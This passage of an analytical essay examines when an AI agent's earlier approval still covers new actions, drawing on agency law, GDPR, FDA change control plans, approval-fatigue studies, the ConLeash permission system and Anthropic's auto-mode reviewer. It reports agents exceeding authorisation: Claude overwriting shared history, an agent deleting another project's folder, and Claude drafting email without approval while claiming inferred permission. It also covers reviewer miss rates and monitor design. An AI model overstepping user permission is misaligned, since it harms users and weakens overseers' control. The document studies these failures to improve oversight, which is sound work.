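The test is harder to rely on with AI because the agent has to apply it to itself. A broker knows that clients care about price, and a client can sue a broker who ignores it. AI agents are less reliable at judging what their users would allow, as Zhang and colleagues' tests of overstepping showed. An AI model also isn't a legal agent, because the Restatement requires an agent to be a person. The company that runs the assistant could be a legal agent if it has agreed to act for the user and under the user's control, but it may only be selling software.

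If a court did treat the company as the worker's agent, several other sections would matter:

- **Sub-agents.** Under section 3.15, an agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The worker could hold the company responsible for a sub-agent they had never heard of.
- **Revocation.** Under section 3.10, a revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it.
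- **Outsiders.** Under section 3.11, the end of an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its "apparent authority". If a restaurant reasonably believes that the assistant can still book tables for the worker, because of something the worker did, the worker may have to honour the booking.
- **Conflicts of interest.** An agent may not use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes without consent. Under section 8.06, the agent must disclose the material facts it knows or should know. The consent must also concern a specific act, or acts "of a specified type" that could be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship.

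Section 8.06 comes close to treating consent as open but bounded. A principal can permit a whole type of act in advance, and can even tell the agent that they don't want to know certain facts. But a company that wanted to train its models on the worker's appointments could not rely on approval of "whatever features the tool gets later", because that phrase doesn't specify a type of act.

Consent to the use of personal data can also lapse under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), although the law sets no time limit. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explains in its Guidelines 05/2020 that how long consent lasts depends on the context, the original scope and what the person expects. If the processing changes "considerably", the original consent is no longer valid and the company needs a new one. It also needs new,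 specific consent to change the purpose or add another. Otherwise asking once can be enough, although the board recommends refreshing consent at appropriate intervals. The guidelines remain the board's full guidance on consent, and its short summary for companies, *Consent under GDPR* (2026), refers readers to them.

The guidelines don't define "considerably", so the test of purpose is easier to apply. Suppose the vendor obtained consent to read appointments to write weekly reports. A newer model that writes the same reports serves the same purpose, but training a model on the appointments doesn't. The vendor can't avoid this limit by describing the purpose vaguely, since the EDPB considers a phrase such as "improving user experience" too vague. It is less clear how broad consent can be under the GDPR when it covers research. Wiertz and Boldt (2022) report in *Evaluating models of consent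 in changing health research environments* that scholars disagree about whether broad consent is acceptable.

Taken literally, the guidelines go further than most philosophers would. If a considerable change invalidates the original consent, the company has no permission for either the old processing or the new. On the philosophical accounts of scope, the company would keep its permission for the old processing but would not have permission for the new.

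The GDPR also requires companies to be able to prove consent. The EDPB suggests that a website could keep details of the session in which the person agreed, together with a copy of the information it showed them. A saved rule such as `mcp__office__mail_report` contains neither. If the software had also stored the description "Mail a report to a colleague", anyone reviewing the approval later could see that the description didn't mention strangers.

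These rules apply only where a company relies on consent, which is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A vendor may rely on its contract with the customer instead. The office worker may be unable to give their employer valid consent at all, because the EDPB doubts that consent is freely given when there is an imbalance of power between employer and employee.

### Changes that require a new consent

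Some laws specify which changes affect an approval. In the United States, the E-SIGN Act of 2000 lets businesses send legally required information electronically to consumers who have agreed to it. The Act's text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2023), also covers later changes in the technology.

A bank that starts sending its notices in a new format must obtain a customer's consent again if the change creates a material risk that the customer won't be able to open or keep them. It must also explain the new hardware or software requirements and tell the customer that they can withdraw consent without a fee. If the bank fails to take any of these steps, the customer may treat the failure as a withdrawal of consent. Notices that the bank sent before a withdrawal keep their legal effect.

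This is a kind of compatibility rule. It makes sense here because the customer agreed to receive documents they could open, but it suits MCP tools badly. A sensible trigger for a new approval therefore depends on what the person originally agreed to.

The customer also has to give or confirm the new consent in a way that reasonably demonstrates they can open the new format. Clicking "I agree" on an ordinary web page might not show this, but clicking it inside a document in the new format would. An assistant could similarly use a real example when it asks for approval. Before it starts attaching files, it could show the worker this week's report with the salary spreadsheet attached. The worker would learn much more from that than from a question about "related documents".

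E-SIGN also requires a business to tell consumers at the start whether their consent covers one transaction or named categories of records. Approval prompts for agents already offer a similar choice between approving one call and setting a standing rule, but the rule usually applies to a tool instead of a category of action.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has no comparable list of changes and relies instead on a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It has long held that a company needs people's affirmative consent, not just a rewritten privacy policy, before it uses previously collected data in ways materially different from those it promised.

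In 2004, the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme. The company had promised not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. It then rented the information to marketers, and later revised its policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. Gateway settled and agreed not to apply material changes retroactively without consent, so no court ruled on the theory. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow training on customers' data could also be unfair or deceptive.

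The distinction between old and new data matters for an agent with a memory, because by the time the vendor changes its terms, the assistant may hold six months of notes that the worker allowed it to keep under the old terms. On the FTC's view, the vendor would need the worker's agreement before using those notes in a materially different way, even if the new terms were clear about future notes. But the FTC's theory rests on what the company promised, so a vendor that reserved wide rights from the beginning would have broken fewer promises.

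### Changes approved in advance

Makers of medical devices in the United States must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a burden for developers of AI products, who may want to retrain them often. In December 2022, Congress gave manufacturers another option, a **predetermined change control plan**. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application.

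The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of such a plan. The agency published the current version, under the same title, in August 2025. The last column below shows a hypothetical plan of the same kind for replacing the calendar assistant's model.

| Part | What it contains | A version for the calendar assistant |
|---|---|---|
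| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned, and how the changed device should perform | Newer versions of the same vendor's model may write the weekly report |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance | The new model first rewrites 20 old reports, and none may mention a medical appointment |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks | A new model may reveal private matters, so it can't read the personal calendar |

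The second part is the most useful addition to Zhang and Zhang's transition envelope, because it sets a test that each listed change must pass. A manufacturer that makes a listed change without running the test, or releases a change that failed it, has departed from the plan. This would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

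Plans can cover both changes engineers make by hand and changes the software makes automatically as it learns. But according to Healthcare Dive, changes must stay within the device's intended use, and Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA recommends a limited number of specific modifications, so a plan to "improve the software as technology advances" would be far too broad.

One authorised device is Caption Health's Automated Ejection Fraction Software. It uses machine learning on ultrasound images of an adult's heart to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The FDA had already cleared an earlier version. The company applied again in September 2022 to add a change control plan and received authorisation in February 2023.

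In June 2026, the FDA wrote the conditions for this type of device into federal regulations with the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). The order identifies two risks from the plan: a planned change might make the software less accurate, or users might misunderstand a change and misuse a device that works as designed. Manufacturers must therefore assess the risks of each planned change. Although advance approval removes the need for a new application, they must also tell users that the device has a plan, describe the changes made so far and the device's current performance, provide a version history, and explain how users will hear of later changes.

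The FDA also guards against gradual drift. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the FDA compares the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, each planned change could lower the standard for the next product. An agent's updates could similarly be compared with the version the user originally approved instead of last month's version.

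So far, most manufacturers of AI devices don't use these plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports this from a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who looked at devices between 2023 and 2025 and called the low use a "missed opportunity". Low use suggests that specifying changes in advance is hard or unattractive, even for companies with regulatory staff, though it doesn't show that the plans work badly.

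The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, its provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose.

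Article 43(4) makes an explicit exception for systems that keep learning after their release. Changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. This is much like an FDA plan, except that for many high-risk uses the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider reads the list of planned changes before the product goes on sale. The provider has an incentive to draw up a generous list. Authorities can inspect the documentation later, but the system may already have changed by then.

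Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system generally becomes the system's provider and takes on a provider's duties. A similar rule could help with agents built from several suppliers' parts, because it would give whoever makes a change a reason to check whether the old assessment still holds.

### Limits on how often a company may ask

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) acknowledges that repeated consent requests cause "click fatigue" and says the GDPR requires companies to find ways to tackle it. A request should not disrupt the service unnecessarily, though some interruption may be needed to make the choice clear. The EDPB's guidelines set no limit on the number of requests.

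In California, a business must wait 12 months after a person opts out before asking for consent again, according to JD Supra's *A Helpful Guide on Data Processing*. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a similar rule for cookies and other access to data on people's devices. A person could refuse with a single click, and the company could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. If the person agreed, the company could not repeat the request while it could still lawfully rely on that consent. The Commission also proposed that browsers and similar software be able to send people's choices to websites automatically.

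The proposed limit applies to each company and purpose separately, so a person who visits a hundred new websites could still face a hundred requests, and a company that was refused could ask again for a new purpose. If a user refused to let the calendar assistant attach salary files, the assistant could not ask about those files again for six months, but it could still ask to send reports without review.

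Other rules push companies to ask more often. According to JD Supra, the FTC told the data company InMarket to refresh consent for precise location data every six months. That requirement is compatible with the Californian rule because it covers people who said yes, while the Californian rule covers people who said no. Someone who said yes may have changed their mind, and the company keeps using their data in the meantime. A refusal may also be out of date, but the person's data is left alone, and repeated requests may wear them down.

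Approval prompts for agents tend to do the reverse. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the user can save an approval but not a refusal, and few office workers are likely to write a deny rule by hand. Adding a "don't ask again" option for refusals would be a simple way to adopt the Californian principle.

### What a regulator can do that a user can't

The FDA's plans depend on a capable reviewer. Its staff can read test results, ask for missing documents, reject a change that is too vague, and act against a manufacturer that departs from the plan. The worker spends a few seconds on a prompt and can usually say only yes or no. If the vendor skipped the test on 20 old reports, the worker would probably never know. Asking users to approve a full change control plan would give the vendor most of the freedom of an FDA plan with almost none of the supervision.

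An employer's software team, a tool marketplace or an independent auditor could do some of the regulator's work, such as reading the plan, running the tests and blocking updates that fail. But passing a safety check doesn't give permission, even when the FDA runs it. An auditor could confirm that a new model keeps medical appointments out of reports, but could not decide for the worker that reports may go out unread.

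The consent rules are easier to apply to AI agents because they put the work on the company. A vendor can store what the user saw when approving a tool, and let the user treat the approval as withdrawn if a notice is missing, without expecting the user to understand software. Someone still has to enforce these duties, since a vendor that ignores them is unlikely to report itself.

Section 3.09 of the Restatement is harder to apply to an AI agent, because it depends on the agent's judgement about what the principal would now accept. That judgement may be too unreliable to decide that an approval is still good, but it could be good enough to raise a doubt. If the assistant has reason to think that the worker might no longer agree, it can hold the report and ask. An unnecessary question would interrupt the worker and briefly delay the report, but the assistant could send the report to a stranger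 if it wrongly assumed that the approval still held.

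## What asking again costs, and how to ask less often

Answering a needless question takes the office worker a few seconds. After a hundred of them, the worker is less likely to read the next one, which may be the one about a stranger's address. Researchers call this approval fatigue and have measured it mostly among people who write software with AI agents and see many prompts.

### How carefully people read prompts

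The problem is older than AI agents. A 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that Android users may overlook or misunderstand the permissions that apps request (cited in Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Studies of browser warnings found that people's responses depend on how a warning looks, and that repeated exposure can reduce their attention (reviewed in Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*).

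Coding agents ask for permission much more often than phone apps do. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Yet users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but the two rates alone can't establish that. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. Someone may also reject a plan just to change one step, while a command like `npm test` rarely needs changes.

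An experiment by Anthropic gives more direct evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the commands to the model that reviews actions in auto mode.

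| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers, all sessions | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Testers, early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | About 5% |
| Auto mode | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed. If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, and 110 would still have got through.

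The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose customer database is at risk. That probably made them less careful, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because people who got through 50 prompts clicked faster than the others from the start. Clearly dangerous commands are the easiest kind for an automated check to recognise.

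Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

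Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The same article says that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone there uses auto mode, so the company does accept the risk itself. Still, a company that doesn't sell such a product should repeat the experiment.

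People missed far fewer threats in a browser game where they approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure, though the conditions were very different. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays and found that the average player missed about a third of the threats. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in ordinary work. Players also knew that the game was testing them, so they were looking for danger, which few people are still doing by the fiftieth prompt of a working day.

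The game is more useful for comparing kinds of threat. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, such as reading stored passwords. They did worst on `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has saved under the name "analyze"; 64.7% approved it. The log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server, but the command looked routine. A tool that has been updated but kept its name is hard to judge for the same reason.

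Players also blocked harmless commands. For example, 45% blocked one that deletes old build files. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Developers describe similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help, since people who were aware of a security incident or a worrying practice approved actions without close review more often than others did. They may have used agents more, although the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, a third of respondents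 said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

### How frequent questions lead to blanket approval

People who tire of prompts can also turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

The 62% includes people who did this only once, and "don't ask again" may cover just a project's tests. The rules users write by hand are more worrying. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad.

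These figures don't show why people did it, but other evidence suggests that the prompts are partly responsible. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people about their habits before a study of a new permission system. Thirteen said they used "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files. Automatic approval by the user contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that didn't make the effects clear contributed to 31.

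If a product asks about everything, many of its users may therefore end up approving requests without considering them. Asking so often also makes their answers harder to interpret. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If the calendar assistant treats 50 quick clicks as evidence that the worker is happy with its choices, it may learn to ask less often when the worker is only tired of being asked.

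### Whether a reflexive click is consent

Suppose the worker has answered 50 prompts today. The assistant asks to mail a report to an outside address, and the worker clicks "Allow" without reading. We can doubt whether the worker was informed, and whether they meant to permit this at all. The click was still voluntary in the ordinary sense, because nobody threatened the worker, and being a little tired doesn't make an adult incompetent to decide who gets a report.

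For philosophers who require actual understanding, the click doesn't validly permit mail to a stranger. Those who require only a fair chance to understand might accept it, because the address was on the screen. But a fair chance depends on more than the text of one prompt, because a company that puts one important question after 50 trivial ones makes the important one harder to notice.

Manson's account requires people to know what they are doing when they use their power to permit, so someone who clicks only to dismiss a window may not be giving consent. Most people who click by reflex probably mean something like "carry on with the usual work". On the intentions account, that is real consent, but only to the usual work. It would cover running the project's tests again, but not sending a report to a stranger.

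Dougherty treats the click as evidence of what the worker meant. A click beneath a clearly displayed address would usually be good evidence, but it is much weaker if the company knows that people who have answered 50 prompts rarely notice even a dangerous command. Dougherty requires more evidence when more is at stake, so such a company could hardly use the click to justify mailing confidential appointments to a stranger. The same click would be enough for a harmless action.

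Clicking "approve" without reading the prompt doesn't show that the worker permitted the action, even if the worker is responsible for the click and may have to pay if something goes wrong. Fatigue therefore makes prompts less useful in two ways: the user catches fewer mistakes, and each approval is less reliable evidence of permission.

### When asking less catches more

Some simple arithmetic shows how a rule that asks fewer questions could catch more harmful changes:

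harmful changes caught = harmful changes × share the rule asks about × share the user notices

Suppose an agent's tools undergo 100 harmful changes, and users notice 5% of harmful changes if the software asks about everything and 17% if it asks only occasionally. These are the late-session and early-session rates from Anthropic's experiment.

| Rule | Share it asks about | Share the user notices | Caught |
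|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every change | 100% | 5% | 5 |
| Selective rule | 20% | 17% | 3.4 |
| Selective rule | 29% | 17% | 5 |
| Selective rule | 60% | 17% | 10.2 |
| Selective rule that misses nothing | 100% | 17% | 17 |

The selective rule does better once it covers more than 5/17, or about 29%, of the harmful changes. But even a perfect selective rule leaves 83 of the 100 harmful changes undetected, so at these rates the user is not a good last line of defence, whichever questions are asked.

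The result depends on how far attention falls. In general, the selective rule has to cover a share of harmful changes larger than

share noticed when asked about everything ÷ share noticed when asked selectively

If the share of harmful changes reviewers notice fell only from 60% to 50%, a selective rule would have to cover more than 83% of harmful changes. It would also have to prompt people rarely enough to keep their attention, and cutting 50 prompts to 45 probably wouldn't be enough. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found in simulations that, beyond some point, sending more actions to a tiring reviewer lets more harm through. That result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the simulations involved no human reviewers.

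Anthropic's rates come from shell commands, and the rates for tool updates are likely to differ. A programmer may see 50 commands in an afternoon, but updates to a particular tool may be weeks apart, so questions about updates might cause little fatigue by themselves. If those questions look like all the other prompts, though, people may click through them out of habit.

Updates can also be harder to judge. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a new optional input called `shell` looks harmless to most office workers. The share of people who notice a problem could therefore start well below 17%. But the software can show exactly what has changed. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. Those developers may simply be more careful, but seeing the changes still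 gives people something definite to check.

Plain wording and personal familiarity may matter too. Yan had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The prompts described actions in everyday language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. People who had to decide on each of the 18 actions blocked about 60% of those that went beyond their request. That rate is much better than the testers', though refusing an unnecessary purchase is a different task from spotting a dangerous command.

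A company could measure the rate for its own staff instead of using one measured elsewhere. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether its overseer catches them. For the calendar assistant, this might be an occasional fake request to mail a report outside the company, which the software would never carry out. If staff approve most of these, the company has good reason not to rely on their approval of real requests.

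### What should trigger a question

Software can use various triggers to decide when to ask, and each misses something.

| Trigger | What it misses | How often it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | Effects that the prompt doesn't show, and anything a tired user doesn't read | Dozens or hundreds of times a day for some programmers |
| Any change | Changes the software can't detect, and new uses of an unchanged agent | After every update, and almost constantly if it includes the agent's memory |
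| Widening | Reworded descriptions, hidden code changes, and a new model that uses the same powers differently | About a third as often as pinning, in the test of 39 tool servers |
| New task phase | Changes within a phase, such as a new recipient once sending has begun | A few times in a long task |
| Expiry date | Everything that happens before the date | On a schedule, even if nothing has changed |
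| The user's stated preferences | Whatever the user didn't think of | As often as the user chooses, which may be nearly always |

Asking at a new phase suits the way many people already want to supervise agents. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants monitored agents and corrected the agents' mistakes. The agents paused to ask at points during the task that were set using a model of how people find and correct errors. Most participants (81%) preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The experiment tested how efficiently people correct mistakes, so it doesn't show that they give better consent at these moments. But the same pauses could serve both purposes. The calendar assistant would stop before sending its first email, when the worker can still say that they want to keep reading drafts.

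Developers also want agents to stop for reasons unrelated to updates. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted a check before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted the agent to pause when their instructions were ambiguous. An unclear instruction can lead an agent to use an unchanged tool in a way the user never intended.

Stated preferences look like the best trigger in principle, since the user decides what matters and, as with meta consent, chooses in advance when to be asked. Yan tested this with another group in the same simulated day. Before the day began, these participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

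The participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions during the day. They saw fewer prompts than the people who decided on every action, about 11 instead of 18. But they blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond their request, compared with about 60% in the other group. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 themselves, and their "allow" rules let through the other 15.

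Yan's experiment doesn't show why people who wrote their own rules then approved more. Setting a rule may have made them feel they had already made the important decision, and all three groups reported feeling highly in control. Not every approval was a mistake. Most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which it hadn't been told to do, and their approval gave it permission. The results are more troubling for private messages, which had nothing to do with the assigned task. Of the 23 people whose rules led to a question about reading them, 17 said yes.

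"Ask" is a reasonable choice for someone who can't predict what the assistant will try to do, but it postpones the decision until the user is busy with something else. Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions each rule would refer back to them, and offering narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a particular recipient but asks about new recipients.

### Reusing earlier answers within limits

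Li and colleagues built a system called ConLeash that works roughly this way. It sits between an agent and its MCP tools and, before each call runs, describes it by where the information comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does with it, such as reading, writing or deleting.

ConLeash then compares this description with what the user has already allowed. It lets a call through without asking the user only if an earlier permission covers the call in every respect. For example, if a user has allowed an agent to read ordinary files in a project folder, the agent can read another such file there, but has to ask before deleting one or reading a file elsewhere on the computer.

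When ConLeash does ask, the user can allow, for example, one file, its folder or a larger part of the project, and the answer becomes a rule for later calls. Users can also write prohibitions in plain language, such as "never send files outside this project". ConLeash translates these into formal rules that no later permission can override.

Sixteen people used ConLeash for some tasks and an ordinary permission system, with the options "allow", "deny" and "always allow", for others. With ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls went through without a question because an earlier permission covered them. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% under the ordinary system. ConLeash's lasting permissions were safer because they had limits, while the ordinary "always allow" covered everything the tool could do. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred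 ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

The study was small, and the participants were trying a system the researchers had built. Their preference also doesn't show that they noticed more harmful requests. A test on real work gives better evidence that the limits have an effect. Li and colleagues replayed 50 sessions from six developers and found 291 calls that went beyond what the user had already authorised. ConLeash detected 278 of them, while a standing permission for the whole tool would have detected none.

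ConLeash would help with the calendar assistant because it looks at each call and doesn't depend on the operator announcing that the mail tool now accepts outside addresses. If the worker has allowed mail only to addresses at the company's own domain, the first report to an outside address should prompt a question. The worker would have to name the domain, though, because ConLeash's vocabulary can't express a general difference between internal and external addresses.

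ConLeash can also fail to ask when it should, because it relies on a language model to describe each call and the description may be wrong. If the model described both drafting and sending mail as writing to the same mail service, ConLeash would probably not detect the move from one to the other. Li and colleagues also assume that tool servers aren't malicious, so a tool that secretly began copying each report to someone else would look the same to ConLeash as before.

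Reusing an answer also assumes that the user would still give it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and criticised some for assuming that one decision applies to all future circumstances. It found a related problem in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, where reopening an old session restored its earlier permissions. ConLeash can't express a limit such as "allow for today", so its permissions would need a separate expiry date.

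### Approving a plan

Another way to ask less often is to have the user approve a whole plan instead of each step. For the weekly report, the assistant might propose to read Monday to Friday's work appointments, summarise them, attach two agendas, and mail the result to four named colleagues. The worker can judge this plan more easily than a series of tool calls, because the steps appear together and the purpose is clear.

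The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, even if many rejections are only requests for a better one. A plan also lets them reject a whole approach, which Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish from refusing one action. If the worker refuses a call that would attach a salary spreadsheet, the assistant may still paste the same figures into the report. The assistant should do neither if the worker strikes salaries from the plan.

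For this to work, the software has to turn the approved plan into limits on what the agent can do. Otherwise the plan is just another instruction, and agents often go beyond their instructions. For example, the software could let the agent send that report only to the four named recipients. The agent would have to ask again before departing from the plan, which many developers seem to want. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of those who had stepped in because an agent changed too much wanted it to check before departing from the original plan, compared with 34% of the others.

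Another advantage of plan approval is that it expires when the task ends. If the mail tool changes on Thursday, Friday's plan needs a new approval anyway. But the worker won't learn about the change unless the plan mentions it, and the tool may do something that no plan describes.

This saves more effort on longer tasks. A plan might replace dozens of prompts in a day of programming. But approving a new plan for every weekly report takes almost as long as reading the report, and a worker who sees a nearly identical plan each Friday may soon stop reading the plans too.

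### What an automated reviewer can take over

If people notice so little, one option is to have a model approve actions for them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model in auto mode is meant to judge whether the user has authorised an action, as well as whether it is dangerous. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. Anything the agent decides to do by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

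Auto mode can arguably substitute for asking the user. People often let someone else decide for them, as when a diner asks a friend to order. A user who knowingly chooses auto mode has delegated decisions to a reviewer with a known set of rules, and may prefer its judgement to their own when tired. On an evidential view of consent, a reviewer that reads everything the user has said could also have better evidence of what they want than a reflexive click provides.

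But even if the reviewer correctly predicts that the user would say yes, the user hasn't yet agreed. The reviewer can only apply permission the user has already given.

The reviewer also misjudges what users have agreed to. In Anthropic's March test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, someone who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says it found no rewording of the reviewer's instructions that fixed this without making the reviewer worse overall.

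The gap was much larger in Li and colleagues' replay, where auto mode stopped six of the 291 calls that exceeded an earlier permission. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary file operation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that auto mode was built to catch inherently risky actions, not to track what each user had previously allowed. Users may also have welcomed some of the 291 calls. Still, auto mode stopped 89% of clearly dangerous commands and only 2% of departures from earlier permission, so it is a much better substitute for the user watching for danger than for the user giving permission.

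Any authority the reviewer has also depends on how it was turned on. Continuing to work after a notice that auto mode is now the default is weaker evidence of a decision to delegate than switching it on after reading about it. Michael and Roesner found a less transparent case in the Claude chatbot. With a tool set to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from the request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

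Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But judging by its own data, sending every doubtful action back to the user would probably achieve little. In the March test, a fast first check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the unauthorised ones. A slower second check then cleared most of the false alarms, but it also cleared some actions it should have stopped, which raised the final miss rate to 17%.

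If the software asked the user about every action that the first check flagged and the second cleared, it would ask about roughly 810 of every 10,000 harmless actions and about five of the 52 unauthorised ones. Even a user who noticed 17% of unauthorised actions would probably catch only one of those five, and might catch none after hundreds of false alarms. It would be better to save the user's attention for the few questions that no reviewer can answer for them, such as whether the calendar assistant may start sending reports that nobody has read.
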